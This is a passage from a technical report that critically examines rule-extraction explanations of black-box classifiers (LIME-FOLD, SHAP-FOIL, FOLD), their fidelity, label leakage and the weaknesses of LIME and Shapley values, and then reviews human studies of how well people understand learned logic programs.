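| ecoli | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 85–93% | 80–88% |
| kidney | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 96–98% | 92–94% |
| voting | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 85–97% | 89–99% |
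| autism | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 94% | 79% |
| ionosphere | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 84–96% | 79–91% |
| heart | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 70–90% | 58–98% |

SHAP-FOIL's average fidelity is between 84 and 96 per cent. Much of this agreement would be expected anyway, because two accurate classifiers must agree on most cases even if they are unrelated. On breast-w, for example, Aleph's rules agree with the SVM on at least 89 per cent of the rows. SHAP-FOIL is definitely more faithful than Aleph only on kidney and autism, where their fidelity ranges don't overlap. On heart, Aleph could even be more faithful.

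Even these ranges hold only if Shakerin and Gupta tested all three on the same rows, which they may not have done. Aleph's scores are identical to those in the LIME-FOLD paper, so they may come from that earlier experiment, which used five-fold cross-validation.

The F1 scores can't replace the accuracies in this calculation, because the SVM's F1 scores probably average over both classes while SHAP-FOIL's cover only the positive class. Recall averaged over both classes in proportion to their size always equals accuracy, and the SVM's recall equals its accuracy on seven of the eight datasets. SHAP-FOIL's recall equals its accuracy on only two.

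### What filtering by importance can hide

LIME-FOLD deletes the facts about features that LIME doesn't return, and this can make a wrong rule look perfect. The following example is constructed to show how. A model answers "yes" only if the features f1 and f2 both hold. We calculate Shapley values from an all-zero baseline, which means that a feature counts as absent until its value becomes known. (The earlier bank examples averaged over unknown features instead.)

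For the input (1,1), the output stays at 0 when the first feature becomes known and rises to 1 with the second. Averaged over the two possible orders, each feature gets 0.5. For the input (1,0), the output is 0 whatever becomes known, so both features get 0. The same is true of (0,1) and (0,0). If the filter keeps only features with a non-zero score, the learner receives this:

| Input | Model's answer | Score of f1 | Score of f2 | Facts after filtering |
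|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | f1, f2 |
| (1,0) | no | 0 | 0 | none |
| (0,1) | no | 0 | 0 | none |
| (0,0) | no | 0 | 0 | none |

The clause `yes(X) :- f1(X)` now fits all four rows. FOIL or FOLD would stop there, because the clause covers no negative examples. On the complete rows, it also covers (1,0), for which the model outputs "no". If the four inputs are equally common, the clause's fidelity is 100 per cent on the filtered data and 75 per cent on the real inputs.

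LIME can lead to the same error because it returns a limited number of features per row. Suppose it returns only one, and each changed feature halves the weight of a copy, as in the background section. For (1,0), LIME's coefficients are 1/3 for the presence of f1 and −2/3 for the absence of f2, so the system records only `-f2`. For (1,1), the two features tie at 2/3, and we suppose LIME returns f1. No other row keeps f1 as a fact, so the same wrong clause fits perfectly. Returning two features would prevent the error here. But in the heart example LIME returns three of 13 features, and a model that requires four conditions at once could cause the same error with three facts per row.

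The filter causes this problem by revealing the model's answer. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* makes this idea precise.

Under this 2024 paper's definition, a method that selects features leaks the label if knowing which features it selected changes the probability of the label. In the table above, a quarter of all inputs are labeled "yes", but none of the inputs without selected features are.

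Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, show that LIME and SHAP can leak in this way because they calculate their scores for a particular class. Features that count against the class get low scores, so someone who looks only at the top features sees a one-sided selection. In one of their examples, a patient's chance of readmission is 55 per cent given the full discharge summary, which includes the phrase "pt denies chest pain". Leaving out "denies" could make the chance appear to be 80 per cent. LIME-FOLD avoids the simplest form of this error by keeping features with negative weights, but its limit on the number of features can still remove the one that matters, as in the example with f1 and f2.

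Cross-validation normally exposes a rule that fits only its training data. It can't do so here if the test rows went through the same filter as the training rows, as they apparently did in the LIME-FOLD experiment. The wrong clause would then get a perfect score in every cross-validation fold.

Filtering also changes what the rules mean. In a theory learned from filtered rows, `chest_pain(X,4)` effectively means "X has type 4 chest pain and LIME returned this feature for X", but a doctor reading the rule sees only the first half. To apply the rule as Shakerin and Gupta did, the doctor would first have to run XGBoost and LIME on the new patient, and would then already know the model's answer. Testing the finished theory on complete rows labelled by XGBoost would show how much this matters, but they report no such test.

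SHAP-FOLD and SHAP-FOIL are less prone to this error. SHAP-FOIL checks each clause against the training data, so it would detect that f1 alone also covers (1,0) and add f2. SHAP-FOLD would select f1 and f2 together, because the pair has a utility of 1 and each feature alone has only 0.5.

As with the tiny bank, the scores for (1,1) can't show whether the model requires both features or only one. With an all-zero baseline, each feature gets 0.5 either way. The input (1,0) distinguishes the models, since f1 gets 0 under "and" but 1 under "or". But if a bank's records contain only applicants who have both qualities or neither, the two models give the same answers and scores on every row, and either rule would have perfect fidelity until someone applied with only one of the qualities.

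### When LIME's scores mislead

The survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists three sources of uncertainty that Tan and colleagues demonstrated in LIME: the random choice of altered copies, how close the copies are to the original, and variation in the explanations between data points. The first is the easiest to reduce. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that the coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of copies grows, though these values still depend on LIME's settings.

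Their results begin with good news. For a linear model, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and features that a model doesn't use get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. The problems come from the way LIME treats numeric columns. By default, it divides each column into four intervals with equal numbers of rows, and its linear fit records only whether a copy falls into the same interval as the original. If a linear model gives feature $j$ the weight $\lambda_j$, LIME's coefficient is

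$$\beta_j = \lambda_j \cdot \frac{1}{p-1} \sum_{k=1}^{p} \left(\mu_{\text{own}} - \mu_k\right)$$

where $p$ is the number of intervals, $\mu_k$ is the mean of the values that LIME samples from interval $k$, and $\mu_{\text{own}}$ is that mean for the interval containing the example.

Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the example has the value 1. With four intervals, the means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the example falls into the interval with mean 2.5. The differences between that mean and the other three add up to 10, so the coefficient is $10/3$ times the model's weight. With five intervals, the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and the example falls into the middle one. The differences cancel out, so LIME gives the feature a coefficient of zero no matter how heavily the model relies on it. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this in an experiment with ten features,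 where changing from four intervals to five brought all the coefficients close to zero.

This could affect LIME-FOLD, although it chooses its cut-points differently. In Shakerin and Gupta's worked example, blood pressure has five intervals, and the patient's reading of 130 falls into the middle one. If the means of the five intervals were 90, 110, 135, 160 and 180, the other four would average 135, the same as the middle one. For a model whose output rises steadily with blood pressure, LIME would then find no effect for this patient, and LIME-FOLD would delete the blood-pressure fact.

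The bandwidth, $\sigma$ in LIME's weighting formula, can have a similar effect. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg tested a slightly simplified version of LIME on the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, with eight other features that the model ignores. With a bandwidth of 1, the two coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model gives both features equal weight. With a bandwidth of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. Under LIME's default weights, changing the bandwidth can't erase a feature of a linear model, but it could reverse the sign of a coefficient for a more complex model trained on wine data. LIME-FOLD ignores signs, so the reversal itself wouldn't matter, but the coefficient passes through zero as it changes sign, and near zero LIME may not return the feature.

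Garreau and von Luxburg also report that LIME produces misleading artefacts for models that divide the input space into regions, such as decision trees. They prove that LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of its explanations of the individual models, again apart from sampling noise. An XGBoost model is a sum of many trees, so an artefact in the explanation of one tree carries over to the explanation of the whole model unless the other trees cancel it.

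An owner can also build a model to deceive these methods. Jethani and colleagues, citing 2020 work by Slack and colleagues, note that replacing feature values makes such attacks easier because it creates inputs unlike real data. For instance, a bank's model could detect applications that look artificial and decide them by income, while deciding real ones by postcode. LIME sends the model mostly artificial applications, so it would report that income matters.

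LIME-FOLD would be harder to deceive completely than LIME alone, because it takes its labels from the model's answers for real rows. Its training data would pair decisions based on postcode with facts about income. It would be hard to find rules connecting the two, and low fidelity on the real rows would be a warning sign. But if income and postcode are closely related, the rules could fit well and the deception would succeed. A method that learned mainly from generated inputs, as TREPAN can, might reproduce the harmless income rule without that warning.

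### When Shapley values mislead

Exact Shapley values avoid the problems of sampling and intervals, but Huang and Marques-Silva argue that they can still rank features wrongly. They count a feature as relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one irreducible explanation, which is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction but would not if any value were removed. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a non-zero value.

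For example, an invented bank's model gives every student a credit limit of $1,000. Other customers get $4,000 if they have a steady job and nothing if they don't. Half of the customers are students, and half have a steady job, independently of whether they are students. For a student without a steady job, being a student guarantees the $1,000 limit, so the job is logically irrelevant.

The expected limit is $1,500 when nothing is known, $1,000 for a student, $500 for someone without a steady job, and $1,000 for this customer, who is both. Student status lowers the expected limit by $500 if it becomes known first and raises it by $500 if it becomes known second, for an average of zero. The lack of a steady job lowers the limit by $1,000 if it becomes known first and changes nothing if it becomes known second, for an average of −$500. Student status therefore gets no credit even though it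 determines this customer's limit, and all the credit goes to the lack of a steady job, which is irrelevant.

The model in this example outputs an amount of money, but the problem also affects yes-or-no models. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute Shapley value is irrelevant to the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are yes-or-no functions in which irrelevant features outrank relevant ones, but it leaves open how common such cases are.

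One defence of Shapley values is that they measure how much learning a feature's value changes the expected output, and learning that a customer has no steady job does lower the expected limit when nothing else is known. That seems a fair defence of the scores in general, but it helps SHAP-FOIL less. The body of a clause is a set of conditions that guarantee its head, so a rule learner needs the kind of relevance that Huang and Marques-Silva describe. SHAP-FOIL adds conditions in order of their Shapley values, so it could add an irrelevant condition before the one that is sufficient, making the clause narrower than necessary. Its accuracy check would still reject a clause that covers too many of the wrong examples, so errors in the ranking are more likely to produce extra conditions and extra clauses than false clauses.

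LIME and SHAP can also disagree. *Symbolic vs Black-Box Explanations* (Sepioło and Ligęza, 2025) trained a random forest to predict how many real solutions a quadratic equation has from its coefficients $a$, $b$ and $c$. The answer depends on whether $b^2 - 4ac$ is positive, zero or negative. LIME often attributed the prediction mainly to $b$, while SHAP often gave more weight to $c$, and neither revealed the formula. The two methods agreed more closely on the iris flower dataset, where simple thresholds work well.

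Sepioło and Ligęza instead recommend grammatical evolution, which searches for a formula by repeatedly varying and selecting candidates. It found the correct formula for the quadratic equations and classified all of them correctly, and they rate its fidelity as high. But their definition of fidelity allows comparison with either the model or the true function. The random forest misclassified 4 to 5 per cent of the equations near the boundary, and the correct formula disagrees with the forest on each of these errors. The experiment therefore supports learning a readable model directly, but not using the formula to explain the forest. It is also limited evidence against LIME and SHAP, because it covers two small tasks and Sepioło and Ligęza rated the methods themselves.

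### Accuracy and fidelity measured side by side

Sapkota, Köhler and Heindorf (2024), in *EDGE*, report accuracy and fidelity separately, which is what the SHAP-FOIL experiment lacks. They explain graph neural networks, which classify objects in a network of relations by combining information from connected objects. Their framework compares two kinds of explanation:

- CELOE and EvoLearner are logical explainers. They learn a class expression, such as "molecules that contain at least two nitrogen atoms", from the network's answers on the training data. CELOE uses ILP and EvoLearner uses an evolutionary search.
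- PGExplainer and SubgraphX are subgraph explainers. They pick out the part of the graph that mattered most for a prediction.

The three datasets concern the affiliations of people at a research institute (AIFB), molecules that may cause mutations (Mutag) and types of rock (BGS). The table gives averages over five runs. The last row is a new calculation from the published precision, recall and accuracy. It estimates the fidelity of a rule that always gives the network's more common answer.

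| Explainer | AIFB, accuracy | AIFB, fidelity | Mutag, accuracy | Mutag, fidelity | BGS, accuracy | BGS, fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CELOE | 72% | 74% | 68% | 68% | 50% | 49% |
| EvoLearner | 65% | 67% | 72% | 69% | 54% | 54% |
| PGExplainer | 86% | 90% | 60% | 76% | 68% | 70% |
| SubgraphX | 80% | 84% | 58% | 74% | 66% | 70% |
| Constant answer | – | about 57% | – | about 66% | – | about 65% |

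On Mutag, EvoLearner has the highest accuracy but PGExplainer has the highest fidelity, so choosing a method by accuracy alone would give a less faithful explanation of the network. EvoLearner's expressions match the true labels more often than they match the network's predictions, although EvoLearner learned only from those predictions. Sapkota and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the Mutag data, which suits logical methods.

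The subgraph explainers have higher fidelity on all three datasets. The logical explainers have higher recall in most comparisons. Sapkota and colleagues attribute this to the greater expressiveness of class expressions, which can contain "or" and count related objects. On BGS, the higher recall seems more likely to come from overly general expressions. The published scores imply that EvoLearner puts more than three quarters of the rocks in the positive class, compared with little more than a third for the network. Both logical explainers have lower fidelity on BGS than they would if they gave the same answer for every rock. But BGS contains only about 150 labelled rocks, so its test set is small.

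The comparison may also favour the subgraph explainers. Sapkota and colleagues don't say how they got a prediction from a subgraph, but the usual method is to run the network on the subgraph alone. If they did this, the network still made the prediction, with less information, whereas a class expression has to replace the network entirely. PGExplainer and SubgraphX also took much longer in most cases. The logical explainers took about a minute on AIFB and Mutag and six minutes on BGS, while PGExplainer took up to 12 hours.

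Sapkota and colleagues mention one earlier system, by Himmelhuber and colleagues, that combines both kinds of explanation. It adds a subgraph explainer's results to the background facts before a logical learner starts. Unlike LIME-FOLD, it doesn't have to delete anything, so in the example with f1 and f2 the learner would still have the fact that f1 holds for (1,0). But the learner could also build a rule from the added facts, such as "yes if the explainer marked f1 as important", and that rule would have the same leak.

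## How well people understand the learned theories

A theory that matches every answer of a black box is still useless to a loan officer who misreads it. Shakerin and Gupta argue that the programs of LIME-FOLD and SHAP-FOIL are easier to understand than Aleph's because they are shorter, but they didn't test this with readers. ILP researchers often assume that people understand such programs. Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, for instance, write in their 2021 survey *Inductive logic programming at 30* that logic programs "can be easily read by humans" because logic resembles natural language.

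### What a clause count leaves out

Suppose FOLD learned this program from a bank's black box:

```
approve(X) :- steady_job(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X)     :- income(X,0).
ab1(X)     :- arrears(X), not ab0(X).
ab0(X)     :- guarantor(X).
```

An applicant has a steady job, arrears, a guarantor and an income in interval 2. To find the decision, a reader has to check whether `ab1` holds. The first clause for `ab1` fails because her income isn't in interval 0. The second requires arrears, which she has, and requires `ab0` to fail, but `ab0` holds because she has a guarantor. So `ab1` fails and the program approves her. While moving between clauses, the reader has to keep track of the fact that arrears count against an applicant because they are under one "not", and that a guarantor counts in favour because it is under two.

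Two clauses without invented predicates give the same decisions:

```
approve(X) :- steady_job(X), not income(X,0), not arrears(X).
approve(X) :- steady_job(X), not income(X,0), guarantor(X).
```

The nested program has one clause if we count only defaults and four if we include exceptions. The unfolded program has two clauses. Both programs contain six conditions. Unfolding can also make a program much longer. A default with three exceptions of two conditions each takes four clauses, but its unfolded form needs eight, because each exception can fail in two ways.

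A clause count also doesn't include what the reader must look up. The condition `income(X,0)` could mean an income below $15,000 or below $40,000, depending on the cut-points, and `blood_pressure(X,5)` in LIME-FOLD's heart program has the same problem. The name `ab1` is also uninformative. A bank could rename it `too_risky`, but no everyday word describes `ab2` in the mushroom program, which combines crowded gills and a lack of odour, each with its own exceptions.

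*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) summarises a 2016 study relevant to nesting, in which Lakkaraju and colleagues compared decision sets, whose rules stand alone, with decision lists, in which a rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. People given a decision set were three times as accurate at describing a class in their own words as people given a decision list, and they answered questions about the model faster and more accurately. Exceptions resemble decision lists because a clause doesn't mean much until the reader has ruled out other clauses. This suggests that SHAP-FOIL's plain clauses may be easier to read than FOLD's defaults, even if the program is somewhat longer.

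### Measuring understanding

In 1988, Donald Michie distinguished three grades of machine learning. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data, and a strong learner also expresses its hypotheses in symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner also teaches its hypotheses to people, who then perform better than they would after studying the data alone. All the rule learners described so far are strong. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) restates the criterion and argues that the test of comprehensibility should be whether people can use a theory correctly.

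Muggleton and colleagues turned this into a measure modelled on reading tests for schoolchildren. The comprehensibility of a program for a group of people is their average accuracy in classifying new cases after they have studied the program briefly and can no longer see it. To find out whether the program helps, researchers compare this with the accuracy of similar people who saw only the training examples. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021), in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, call the difference the explanatory effect:

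$$E_{ex} = C_{ex} - C$$

Here $C_{ex}$ is the average accuracy with an explanation based on the learned theory, and $C$ is the average accuracy without it. The theory is beneficial if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative.

### Family relations under other names

In their first experiment, Muggleton and colleagues tested whether invented predicates make programs easier to understand. The 78 participants were cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had all passed a Prolog course. They read four programs about family relations, in which the relation to be understood was called only `p`. For great-grandparents, one version listed all eight combinations of mothers and fathers as separate clauses. The other used an invented predicate. With new variable names and the last two clauses swapped, it reads:

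```
p(A,D)  :- p1(A,B), p1(B,C), p1(C,D).
p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
```

Half of each student's programs included `p1`, which means "parent". Some students saw the words `father` and `mother`, while others saw `q1` and `q2`. For each program, students answered seven questions, such as whether `p` holds for two given people, and suggested a meaningful name for `p`. The table gives average scores out of seven. The scores for all students were calculated for this report from the published group averages.

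| Relation | Clauses without `p1` | Clauses with `p1` | Students who named it correctly | Their score | Score with a wrong name | Score, all students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grandfather | 2 | 3 | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 | 5.7 |
| grandparent | 4 | 3 | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 | 5.9 |
| great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 | 6.2 |
| ancestor | 4 | 4 | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 | 4.2 |

Clause counts don't predict these scores. Students did best on great-grandparents, the relation with the longest program, and worst on ancestors, where both versions have four clauses. The ancestor program is recursive, meaning `p` appears in its own definition, so readers have to apply the same clauses repeatedly. The order of the programs may also have affected the scores. Everyone worked through them in the order of the table, so practice could have helped with great-grandparents and fatigue could have hurt with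 ancestors.

Shortening the program had little effect. Muggleton and colleagues measure length by counting every predicate and variable, and `p1` reduces the great-grandparent program from 96 symbols to 24. Students who saw `q1` and `q2` and answered the questions before naming anything gave about 1.6 more correct answers with `p1`. This was the only benefit reported, and it was marginally significant (p = 0.09).

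Naming had a clearer connection with understanding. For every relation, students who named it correctly scored higher than those who named it wrongly, by 0.98 to 2.67 points. Students who are better at Prolog would probably do better at both tasks, so this doesn't prove that a good name helps. But in a pilot study with 16 computer science students, some wrote names next to the predicates before answering, without being told to, which suggests that they found names useful.

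The grandfather result needs particular caution because the printed version with `p1` doesn't define a grandfather. It covers both parents of a person's father, so it includes the father's mother and excludes the mother's father. If students saw this version, it could help explain why so few of them gave the expected name.

The second experiment tested Michie's criterion. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a fictitious chemistry problem so that participants couldn't recognise it, and used the ILP system Metagol to learn the rule. Participants couldn't work out the relation from examples, but they could apply Metagol's definition correctly. Muggleton and colleagues consider this the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning, though they tested only one short rule and chose a relation that is hard to discover but easy to apply.

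### When an explanation makes people worse

Ai and colleagues looked for harmful effects as well as benefits, using noughts and crosses. Most adults already play that game well, so the researchers disguised it as the Island Game. Players take turns occupying nine territories, and the first to hold a whole island or three territories with the same resource wins. The winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses.

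An ILP system called MIPlain learned rules for positions that the first player can win in one, two or three of their own moves. Written as a single clause, the rule for two moves is:

```
win_2(A,B) :- move(A,B), number_of_pairs(B,x,2),
              number_of_pairs(B,o,0).
```

A pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. Under the two-move rule, player x moves from position A to position B to get two pairs and leave the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair, so x wins on the next move. Under the longer three-move rule, x must first create exactly one pair and then, after the opponent blocks it, be in a position where the two-move rule applies.

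Participants saw pictures of positions with short texts that the researchers had translated from the rules, including comparisons with wrong moves. They didn't see the clauses themselves. The control group saw similar positions and the correct moves, but no explanations. Both groups answered 15 questions before the training and 15 afterwards.

Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They analysed the 58 whose initial scores were close to average, 29 in each group. In the table, "cheaper to apply" means that using the rule takes less mental work than searching through the possible moves.

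| Moves needed to win | Rule short enough? | Rule cheaper to apply? | Result with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | yes | no | no significant benefit |
| two | yes | yes | better than the control group (p = 0.028) |
| three | no | yes | worse than before the training (p = 0.005) |

The two middle columns correspond to the two bounds of what Ai and colleagues call the cognitive window. One limits the size of the space of programs that a learner must search to acquire the rule. With $m$ templates for clauses, $p$ predicates, at most $j$ conditions per clause and $n$ clauses, this size is

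$$m^n\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

For the game, $m = 4$, $p = 2$ and $j = 2$, so each additional clause multiplies the space by 32. Two clauses give about 1,000 possible programs, four give about a million, and the seven clauses of the unfolded three-move rule give about 34 billion. Ai and colleagues propose that a theory that exceeds the group's limit makes people perform worse.

The other bound concerns using a rule after learning it. Ai and colleagues estimate the mental work by adding up the symbols in every step of the program's execution. They compare the total with that of a program that uses only the basic rules of the game. If the learned theory's total isn't lower, the theory should bring no benefit. For example, no explanation makes it easier to win in one move, because the player only has to complete a line.

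The harm in the three-move case probably came from incomplete learning. A player who remembers "make one pair" but forgets what has to follow may create a pair that does not lead to a win. When asked to describe their strategies, few participants could describe more than a small part of the three-move rule. From these descriptions, Ai and colleagues inferred a limit of two clauses for the online participants and four for a group of students.

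The results fit the two bounds, but this is a weak test because the size limits came from the same experiment, there were only three rules, and the positions were harder for some rules than for others. The comparison among students showed no clear effect, with only two people who had no explanations and seven who did. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses also gave no consistent results.

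Teaching a complex theory in stages might reduce the harm. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) report in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* that people understood concepts better when they learned them in order of increasing complexity. One could teach a default theory this way by starting with the default and adding one level of exceptions at a time.

### Explanations written by language models

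Researchers wrote the templates for the texts in the game experiment by hand. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this step with a pipeline, which they called LENS in an earlier version of the paper. An ILP system learns logic programs, two language models specialised in code describe them in plain English, and a third model combines the descriptions into one explanation. Language models then rate the explanation for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and depth.

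The judges, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, rated the pipeline's explanations higher than the hand-written templates from the earlier experiments. The pipeline also generally did better than asking a single model to explain the programs directly. But the judges sometimes missed serious errors. They gave scores of 8, 6 and 9 to an explanation from direct prompting that described a method that fails on many circuits. The researchers therefore checked the highest-rated explanations themselves before showing any to participants.

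Participants in the human trial used electrical circuits to learn how to find a fault with as few tests as possible. The best test divides the possible faults into two equal groups, so that either result eliminates half of them. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four provides 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven provides only 0.54. After the training, participants chose the first test in 15 new problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list. Their scores depended on how much information the chosen test would provide.

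Of the 144 participants in the analysis, 40 learned without explanations, 62 received the pipeline's explanations and 42 received short ones written by experts. In the planned comparison, the groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). The latest version's subtitle says that such explanations "do not yet suffice" for teaching people this strategy.

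Ai and colleagues then looked at the 56 participants who had done well on their first problem. On circuits, those given expert explanations did better than those given no explanations (p = 0.046) or the pipeline's explanations (p = 0.038). The pipeline's explanations again gave no advantage. This analysis was exploratory and split only 56 people into three groups, so it needs replication.

The difference is probably due to length. The experts stated the central rule briefly, while the pipeline's explanation of how to choose a test introduces four named tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator", and then gives five steps for using them. The judges' criteria included clarity and concision, but also depth and detail. Asking for shorter texts might help, but the trial didn't test that. No group read the logic programs themselves, so the trial can't show whether putting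 them into words made them easier or harder to use.

### From known concepts to black boxes

None of these experiments tested a theory extracted from a classifier. Participants learned concepts with correct answers, such as who is a grandparent or which move wins, and the theories described those concepts exactly or almost exactly. A theory extracted from a black box usually disagrees with it on some cases. Suppose a reader applies the rules correctly in 95 per cent of cases and the rules have a fidelity of 90 per cent. If the two kinds of error are independent and there are two classes, the reader predicts the black box correctly in $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 86$ per cent of cases. Testing only whether people can apply the rules would miss most of these errors.

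The programs also differ in form. The family and game programs contain neither negation as failure nor numeric intervals, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about how well people understand defaults with exceptions. The result on naming is still concerning, because students could recognise `p1` as "parent" from a concept they already had, whereas a reader of the mushroom program has no such concept for `ab2`.

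The size limits of two and four clauses don't apply directly to theories that explain classifiers, because the game rules build on one another and players had to use them from memory. A doctor can consult SHAP-FOIL's six clauses as needed and check each one separately. FOLD's programs are harder to check this way because a default can't be applied without its exceptions.

Prior knowledge could matter more with real data than it did in these experiments, because the chemistry problem and the Island Game prevented people from relying on what they already knew. A doctor who reads that heart disease is likely between the ages of 35 and 52 may assume it is at least as likely at 60, and so mispredict the program's output.

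The same measure would work for extracted theories if people were scored against the black box's answers. One group would study past applicants and the model's decisions, and another would also see the learned program. Both would then predict the model's decisions on new applicants. Giving some readers the nested program and others its unfolded version would show whether exceptions make a theory easier to understand or only shorter.
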